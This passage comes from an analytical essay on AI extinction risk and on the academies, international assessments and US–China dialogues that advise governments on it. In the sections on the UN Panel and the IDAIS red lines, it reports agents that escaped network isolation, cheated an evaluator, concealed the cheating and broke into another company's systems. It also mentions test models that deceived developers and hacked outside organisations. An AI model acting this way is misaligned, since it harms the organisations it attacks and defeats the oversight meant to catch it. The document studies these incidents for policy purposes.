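The inference from mathematics to other fields is less secure. Software can check a formal proof automatically, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Hacking is similar because an attack either succeeds or fails. The Hugging Face break-in was also already direct evidence of what AI agents could do. But someone has to test a new pathogen in a laboratory, which is slow, and the success of propaganda depends on how people react to it. A model could still give dangerous advice on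 either subject, but it isn't safe to infer its skill there from its proofs. The phrase "we must assume" is a rule for cautious planning rather than a finding.

Great ability in an AI system does not by itself imply extinction. Mathematicians have no special knowledge of whether a system would pursue the wrong goals or whether people could correct it, and the signatories claimed only that the warnings deserved to be taken seriously. That does follow from what they had seen, because a common reason for dismissing the warnings was that the systems weren't very capable.

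Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of the risk. Until recently he worried more about climate change, and he admits that specialists had long ago answered his objections to the extinction argument. Even so, he thinks mathematicians have useful training for the problem, and he now advises an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was giving up mathematical research.

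Concern for their own field may also be part of why mathematicians are alarmed for humanity. Five days before the letter to Nurse, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published a letter about their profession rather than extinction. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that they called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", because the companies wanted solutions while mathematicians wanted understanding.

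Only three months earlier, mathematicians had given governments a quite different warning. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, backed by more than 150 professors, told governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) lists the International Mathematical Union among the declaration's endorsers. The declaration also covered unreliable results, missing credit and dependence on expensive private technology, and those concerns still hold. But by September, a minister who had taken the profession's advice about hype would have been badly prepared, because models were improving so quickly that an official position could be out of date within months. That is a reason for a society to avoid pronouncing on what AI can't do, and perhaps also to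 respond faster than its committees normally work.

### Positions taken by other societies

Other academies have mostly offered help without judging how likely a catastrophe is. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, Britain's four national academies welcomed the progress made at the 2023 summit and promised that their experts would help watch for and respond to risks. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences held a forum in 2024 on what AI means for science, and their presidents wrote of both promises and challenges in the foreword to *US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (Royal Society and National Academy of Sciences, 2025). The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences are also listed as reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but reviewing a draft does not commit them to its conclusions.

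Computing societies have been more closely involved in the debate but no more united. In April 2023, a week after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published their own letter. They acknowledged errors, bias, lost privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, and asked for more research and broader cooperation. That July, more than 1,300 people signed an open letter organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing, which described AI as a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. The one-sentence statement on extinction had appeared less than two months earlier, so an official looking for the profession's view could have found two groups of qualified signatories who disagreed.

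### A royal meeting

On 17 September, the day after the mathematicians wrote to Nurse, King Charles III opened a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity. The guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI.

The King used stronger words than most academies have. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him asking for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". He linked "existential dangers" to AI "falling into the wrong hands", which is misuse, but he also wanted reassurance that people would not lose control of their destiny. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, helped to run the discussions after his speech, and he took no part in them. The Standard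 reports that Buckingham Palace expected the meeting to begin a process of drawing up common principles for AI.

A British monarch is supposed to stay out of political disputes, so the King could hardly have endorsed a slowdown, which probably helped attract guests. Huang, who opposes a coordinated pause and told reporters that some "myths" about AI needed debunking, would have had little reason to attend a meeting called to support one. Hassabis told the same audience that the chance of a serious accident was "definitely non-zero". Everyone could accept the invitation because it didn't commit them to a position, and Gioino saw no clear path from the meeting to the consensus the King had asked for. The meeting may have made it easier for the guests to talk again, but it is not evidence that they agreed.

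### From expert agreement to public opinion

People who seek endorsements usually assume that the public will worry more and demand more from governments if it learns that experts agree. Psychologists have studied this assumption most closely for climate change. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model. In this model, people who learn that 97 per cent of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet raise their estimate of scientific agreement. They then become more likely to believe in human-caused warming and to worry about it, which increases their support for action.

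In the original experiment, with 1,104 Americans, reading about the 97 per cent figure raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Van der Linden and colleagues reported the same chain of effects in a replication with 6,301 Americans in 2019. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, and found that a single message raised perceived scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but people's own beliefs by only 0.12.

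Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, including van der Linden, ran the broadest version of the experiment in 2024, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The last column of the table shows where the average person who read the message would rank among people who didn't, with 50 per cent meaning no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Average reader ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68 per cent |
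| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52 to 54 per cent |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52 per cent |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 per cent |

Only the effects on perceived agreement and on beliefs were statistically significant. A third group also read that 88 per cent of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but this made no further difference.

Supporters of the model reply that the effect on support for policy is indirect. People who raise their estimate of expert agreement also tend to change their beliefs, and those who change their beliefs tend to support more action. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, objected in 2017 that this shows only that the opinions change together. The researchers had randomly assigned the message but not the beliefs, so the fair test was whether people who saw the message supported more action than those who didn't. When Kahan reanalysed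 the original data, he found no meaningful difference.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support by 0.5. Support then rises by 0.47 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.05. With roughly 3,500 people in each group, the 27-country experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect that small. Its range of uncertainty for the effect on policy support was −0.03 to 0.07, but even 0.07 would be a tiny change. In 2021 Jacob Rode and colleagues combined 76 American experiments that used many kinds of climate message, and also found policy support harder to shift than belief.

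A message about AI would be harder to write because there is no 97 per cent agreement to report. The most accurate claim might be that 70 per cent of the authors surveyed want society to give safety research a higher priority. It would be just as true to say that half of researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or less, but that might reassure people. An academy can't announce a consensus that doesn't exist, though one proposal is for the AI conference NeurIPS to help form one. There may also be fewer minds to change, since most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll already wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence.

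### Experiments on AI warnings and on officials

Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments with news headlines that warnings about AI can make people more worried. But they varied the danger that the headlines described, not the number of experts behind the claim, so their experiments can't show whether an academy's endorsement would add to the effect. Field's small experiment suggests that AI researchers are harder to persuade than the public.

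Officials may react differently from voters because it is their job to act on advice. The best experiment on this concerns tax collection rather than AI. In a study published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, a large effect on policy from one meeting. However, the letters were cheap, they brought in money, and a mayor could order them without asking anyone. Responding to an AI emergency would be much harder and would need other countries to cooperate. The experiment is more encouraging for an academy that asks for something small, such as a government test of new models before their release.

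### When experts disagree in public

Public disagreement can cancel the effect of a consensus message. In 2017 van der Linden and colleagues told some of 2,167 Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a petition whose organisers claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists rejected human-caused warming, and their estimates fell by about 9 points. People who saw both hardly changed their estimates. When the researchers first warned people about misleading petitions and explained that some of the petition's names were fake, the consensus message kept about two thirds of its effect.

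Even accurate reporting can make experts seem more divided than they are. In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler told participants how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side had more trouble telling the questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from those that split them. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in 2014 that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy.

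On AI, the public has seen plenty of dissent. Five days after the mathematicians declared an emergency, members of the UN's scientific panel on AI criticised apocalyptic talk at an event in New York. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and signed the 2023 statement on extinction, wanted to discuss both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. He saw little point in shouting, because people who disagree can shout just as loudly, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

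Van der Linden and colleagues could warn people about the petition because its organisers had misrepresented what climate scientists think. AI researchers do disagree about the risk of extinction, so campaigners would mislead people by warning them to ignore the dissenters.

Having one body describe the uncertainty may be better than having rival experts argue about it in public. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving a range around a number, such as an unemployment figure, reduced people's trust in it only slightly. In a review the same year, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that such ranges usually did little harm to people's attitudes, while open conflict among experts tended to do more. An academy could use the Royal Society's 2010 climate guide as a model for one on AI, listing the need for more safety research among the points most researchers agree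 on and the probability of extinction among those they still dispute.

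## International scientific assessments

The Royal Society's climate guide was one country's summary of the science. Governments negotiating with each other need a summary they all accept, because each may suspect the others' scientists of arguing for their own countries' interests. For this they use assessment bodies, which are panels that review existing research and report what is known and what is disputed. The best-known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Geden (2025) describes part of its role as social, since it gives countries "a shared basis of reality" for dealing with the climate.

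### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Governments asked the IPCC to review what scientists know about climate change, its effects and possible responses, without recommending policies. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC does this. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists chooses authors for their expertise while balancing region, discipline, institution and gender, and the authors must declare conflicts of interest. Outside experts then review the drafts in several rounds.

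The authors try to agree on findings through discussion rather than by voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. The panel also publishes dissenting comments from authors and reviewers.

In the last step, government delegates approve the report's Summary for Policymakers line by line. Officials mostly read this summary because the full report runs to thousands of pages. Delegates can demand changes, but the scientists can veto any that misrepresent the evidence. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a draft sentence about an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. After a long argument over the adjective, participants settled on "discernible".

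The weaker word was a valuable concession because a government that has negotiated every sentence can hardly complain later that foreign scientists imposed the findings on it. Negotiators in the UN climate talks are also not supposed to reopen an approved summary.

One drawback of international scientific assessments is that they are slow. The IPCC produced six full assessments in its first 37 years. The cutoff for new research in its 2021 physical-science volume was the end of January, and governments approved the summary in August.

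The process also encourages caution, which matters more for existential risk. Authors agree most easily on outcomes they can quantify, and critics have long complained that extreme possibilities get less attention as a result. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because there was too little research to estimate them. The IPCC disclosed this, but a reader who missed the qualification would have found the range reassuring. Bommasani notes that extreme risks are also the ones AI experts disagree about most.

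### Three assessments of AI

Governments at a summit in Britain in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Singapore hosted the first of the meetings that produce the Singapore Consensus. Unlike the IPCC, these three efforts don't need governments to approve their wording.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | Singapore Consensus |
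|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Review climate science | Review research on the risks of general-purpose AI | Review AI's opportunities, risks and effects, except military ones | Agree on priorities for safety research |
| Authors | Scientists whom a bureau picks from nominations | Writers under a chair, with advisers whom governments nominate | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Conference participants, led by a steering committee |
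| Treatment of disagreement | Fixed terms for probability; published dissent | Descriptions of rival views | Broad consensus required for findings | Policy disputes left out |
| Government approval of wording | Line by line, for the summary | None | None | None |
| Frequency | About every six years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs | Yearly so far |

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. According to Bommasani, who helped to write that edition, 96 experts contributed to it. They included advisers nominated by the EU, the OECD, the UN and 30 countries, among them China and the United States. The writers had the final say over the content and could cite work that no journal had reviewed if they judged it original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. Many important AI results first appear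 in company reports, so waiting for journals would have made the assessment much more out of date.

That edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities this would take, but no agreement about the following several years. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

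More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and staff from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed it. The United States did not back this one. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the report said that AI systems now showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, though not at levels that could enable it, and called the risk unusually ambiguous.

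Readers can use such wording to support opposite conclusions. In October 2026, the Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* cited the report as evidence that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". That is accurate, but the report found that experts disagree about the danger, not that they agree it is small. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence start from the same lack of consensus and conclude that nobody should build such a system yet. An official who learns only that experts disagree still has to decide which side should bear the burden of proof.

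The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began with more formal authority. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which passed without a vote. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its members serve as individuals and its findings do not need UN approval. The Panel covers only non-military AI, which is a serious gap because military advantage is one of the main reasons states race to develop AI.

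Choosing the members was more contentious. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour. Many poorer countries cannot evaluate advanced AI for themselves. Guterres said the Panel would let every state take part "on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026).

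The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's authority. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the Panel's first report. The Panel doesn't need line-by-line approval from governments, so Washington couldn't delay or dilute that report. But Washington also never had to agree to the text, so it can more easily ignore it.

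The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) states that the Panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements without prescribing policy. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, said members had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The Panel's summary of the report lists seven subjects, from the economy to child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The summary also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act well but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear.

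Bengio added that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. That claim is weak by itself, since nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either. But the Panel also found growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. This makes the claim more significant, because engineers normally establish that a machine is safe by watching how it behaves, and deception makes that method less reliable.

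### What the Singapore Consensus leaves out

Singapore hosted researchers from competing countries and companies in April 2025 and again in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition of the resulting document (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

The 2025 edition sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once in use. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. On loss of control, the contributors especially want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now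 use to supervise other AI systems. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as limiting an agent to the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

Bengio and colleagues stress that this is a consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". They argue that competitors lose little or nothing by agreeing on where research should go. This also made the agreement possible. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible can want better tests just as much as someone who expects it by 2030. The contributors did not have to agree on how likely a disaster is, whether companies should slow down until the research is finished, or what should happen if that research fails.

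They also did not settle who must use the results. A company that ignores existing safety methods may also ignore better ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability.

The research could still make a harder agreement easier to reach. It might show which AI abilities are dangerous, and students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated far better when they knew where the danger began. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also favours restraint.

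### The UN Panel on the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, the UN Panel published a brief about it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The members released it unedited so that world leaders would have it at the start of the General Assembly's main week. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel did not investigate the incident itself.

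Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, all without a person directing the individual steps.

The Panel offered two compatible explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic security. Network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

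Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's reasoning about the second explanation. Making a system more competent usually helps if it fails because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, but can make matters worse if it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel attributed the break-in to competent pursuit of the wrong goal because the agents' actions consistently worked together towards cheating on an evaluation, which random mistakes would be very unlikely to produce.

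The right remedy depends on which explanation matters more. The Korea Times editorial blamed such incidents mostly on flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can reduce, much as Mark MacCarthy had. Better isolation might well have prevented this break-in, but it would not have changed the agents' tendency to cheat. The Panel also doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

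The Panel has strong evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The agents were being trained and tested in cybersecurity, where the task is often to find a way into a computer system, so they may have been unusually likely to break into one. Bengio pointed out that researchers had observed misaligned goals elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

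The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. It also did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. At an event that day, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", which experts still disagree about (The Straits Times).

The Panel's definition of loss of control is also broader than the one in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. It requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for a time by this definition, though not by the earlier one, because people stopped them. An official comparing the two documents could easily mistake the new definition for new evidence.

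The Panel's one firm conclusion was that risk management needs "far greater attention and resources" because the possible events are so severe, even though their probability is uncertain and experts still debate the best response (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*). This applies the precautionary principle, which Bengio had earlier urged AI companies to adopt.

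The precautionary principle has a mild form and a strict one. In the mild form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective precautions. Governments endorsed this form for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. In the strict form, a developer must show that a product is safe before selling it, as drug companies must. The Panel's conclusion requires only the mild form, while the Statement on Superintelligence uses something closer to the strict one.

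Even in its mild form, the argument for precaution needs more than a severe harm. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a measure that made it 0.1 percentage points less likely would be worth up to $100 billion. This calculation doesn't require knowing whether the original probability was 2 per cent or 20, but it does require evidence that the measure would have that effect. The Panel admits that the best response is still under debate, so its argument is a stronger case for spending more on research into what works than for any particular restriction.

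The Panel reviewed practices in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and presented options rather than recommendations. The options include incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers, AI systems that monitor agents, and ways to shut an agent down in an emergency. Wright says the Panel "called for" several of these, which suggests that readers find it hard to tell an option from a recommendation.

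### A conference that could form a consensus

The International AI Safety Report gathers and summarises researchers' evidence and any existing consensus. But Bommasani thinks no established body brings AI researchers together to work out a consensus on policy questions where they don't yet have one. Bommasani would not give this job to the report's writers, who already spend many months on the summary, or to the AI summits, which are too political for it.

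Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to help build scientific consensus. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Bommasani argues that policymakers would have reason to trust a consensus formed there because so many scientists can take part and the conference has a high reputation. NeurIPS could try a year-round working group, a special track for papers that survey opinion or compare conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference.

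The first topics would be technical questions that laws already depend on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run tests that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tests those are. An order from President Biden applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to danger.

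Bommasani expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers. Bommasani expects others to say that the field is too divided, and answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and that people with different expectations can still agree on how to measure something. For example, experts broadly accept that the risk of releasing a model openly depends on how much danger the release adds to what already exists, though they disagree about how much that is.

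This approach works well for questions about tests and thresholds but poorly for questions about extinction. Climate scientists converged partly because the planet kept warming while they argued, but no comparable measurement will reveal the probability of extinction in time. Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in how it might escape control. Field's survey, which went mainly to NeurIPS authors, found that most participants were barely familiar with instrumental convergence. The conference also relies heavily on AI industry funding and has many industry staff among its participants, which Bommasani would manage with conflict-of-interest rules.

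Bommasani's paper predates the UN Panel. The Panel may now provide some of the missing discussion among experts, since its 40 members include only broadly accepted findings and so have to work out together which ones they can accept. Their agreement does not show that the wider field agrees, but surveys at NeurIPS could test whether it does.

### Speed, company data and hidden dissent

The preliminary report estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows by a factor of three to eight in a year. Over the six years or so between IPCC assessments, it would grow by a factor of roughly 1,200 at the slower rate and 260,000 at the faster one. An AI equivalent of the IPCC would therefore have to report more often than the IPCC does. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly, which is why Bengio's team published two short updates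 in the autumn of 2025 and the UN Panel issues briefs.

Producing assessments faster does not help if the evidence is missing. Climate scientists take their own measurements of the atmosphere, whereas much of what outsiders know about the newest AI systems comes from the companies that build them. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports the UN Panel's warning that existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies disclose. The Hugging Face case was unusually well documented because the victim was another company and METR investigated. If agents misbehave only on their developer's own computers, outsiders may never hear of it. The Panel also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Even the Korea Times editorial, which said there was no reason for panic, called on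 Congress to make companies confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents.

The three efforts also share people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel, and sits on the Singapore Consensus's 14-member steering committee and the NeurIPS advisory board. Four others on the steering committee, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, contributed to the 2025 Safety Report, as did two of the Singapore document's three lead writers. Max Tegmark, whose institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, is also on the steering committee. Because of this overlap, a minister who finds the same warning in all three documents should not count it as three independent opinions.

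Researchers who are less worried about existential risk also helped write these documents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider AI a normal technology, both contributed to the 2025 Safety Report, and Joelle Barral, who criticised "investing in fear", belongs to the UN Panel. Their participation makes the points of agreement more credible, but readers may still be unable to see where the contributors disagreed.

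Suppose 30 of the Panel's 40 members put the chance of a severe loss of control within ten years at 1 per cent, and the other ten put it at 30 per cent. All 40 could accept a sentence saying that the probability is uncertain. They could also accept it if they all put the chance at about 8 per cent, the average of the divided group's estimates. If the members were divided, a minister would want to ask each group what it had noticed that the other had missed, but could not tell from the agreed sentence that they disagreed.

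The Panel could publish its members' estimates anonymously, with their reasons. The numbers would be no more reliable than those in the surveys, and newspapers would probably quote the highest. But the minister would at least know that a quarter of the Panel was seriously alarmed.

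## Talks between scientists of rival states

Experts from rival states can tell one another things in private that they would not put in a published assessment. In a track-two dialogue, they meet unofficially to prepare or support official talks. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so they can try out ideas that an official could not mention without seeming to make an offer.

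If two governments want to ban underground nuclear tests but neither trusts the other to obey, their seismologists can first work out together whether instruments can tell an explosion from an earthquake. The scientists then take the answer home to their own officials, who might have suspected a trick if they had heard it from the other government. If negotiations follow, the delegations already have wording that experts on both sides understand in the same way, and each knows someone to call on the other side. The method fails if the experts have no access to their own officials, or if they only repeat what those officials told them to say.

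### What Pugwash achieved

The Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, are the usual example. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended the first in 1957, including three from the Soviet Union and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. China stopped taking part in the early 1960s and returned in the 1980s.

Official papers show the influence of Pugwash most clearly on nuclear testing. At a conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested putting sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each other's territory, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea and offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's government wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled. The 1963 treaty did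 not include the stations and left underground tests legal.

Khrushchev also believed that two to four inspections would satisfy Washington, because of something an American negotiator had supposedly said in a private conversation. The Americans denied it. Informal contacts can mislead a government about what its rival will accept.

The bigger claim for Pugwash is that it helped bring about limits on missile defences. At a conference in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would fuel the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument when he met President Johnson in June 1967. Five years later, his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

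In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to argue that contacts with Western scientists helped Soviet scientists change their leaders' minds about nuclear testing and missile defence. In Evangelista's account, very few people could reach the leaders of such a centralised state, but those who did could change policy quickly.

How much Pugwash contributed to the treaty is still disputed. The Soviet defences around Moscow worked poorly, and the United States had decided in 1967 to build a system that Soviet leaders had reason to think would be better. These would have been good reasons to sign even if the scientists had not met in India. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Soviet leaders in July 1967 in favour of a moratorium on missile defences, but did not persuade them.

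Critics doubted that the Soviet participants were independent, since the Communist Party decided who could attend the talks. But a scientist whom the party trusted was also more likely to be listened to at home.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Computer scientists began something similar in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened Western and Chinese colleagues at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted red lines, with any system that crossed them shut down immediately, but left most of the details for later.

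They filled in the details in Beijing in March 2024, where Geoffrey Hinton joined them. The Beijing statement set five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions to gain undue power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

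The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 arguably crossed the Beijing statement's fourth line, depending on what counts as serious harm, and came close to crossing the fifth when they tried to hide their cheating. The statement did not oblige anyone to shut them down.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was mostly about enforcement. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *AI could soon be beyond our control* (2024), the signatories wanted each country to have an authority that responds to AI incidents and cooperates with its counterparts abroad. An international body would later ensure that states adopted minimum precautions, such as registering models and setting "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger action. The signatories also proposed global funds for research on safety and on ways to verify it. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems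 would not cross the red lines. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints the statement, states could penalize noncompliance by restricting access to their markets.

Hinton, Yao and others met again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The signatories cited tests in which researchers had already caught AI systems deceiving their developers. They called for safety checks by developers and outsiders before release, red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. As of March 2026, Shanghai was the latest meeting listed by IDAIS.

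The main change over these two years was that the scientists went from wanting companies to spend more on safety, in Oxford, to wanting them to prove that their systems were safe, by Venice. Proving safety is much harder, partly because nobody yet knows how to do it.

Several of the Chinese participants have good access to officials. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' page of signatories, lists Yao as a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which educates much of China's elite, and as head of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xi Jinping publicly praised his work in a 2024 letter. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. Fu Ying, another participant, is a former vice foreign minister. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, knows the industry better than he knows the ministries. None of them decides policy, and outsiders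 cannot easily tell how often policymakers ask for their advice.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said a particular aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

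Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of AI talks in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system on 20 September and that the talks left out export controls on chips.

Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. The two countries would hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American announcement uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI, but the agreement is not specifically about superintelligence.

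Trump and Xi did not agree to slow AI development. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought China wanted to hold America back because America was at least a year ahead.

The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take the intrusion for an attack unless Washington quickly warned them that it was an accident. But a government can only report what it knows, and OpenAI needed days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own test. Beijing might also doubt the warning, because a state that had launched a real attack could call it an accident too.

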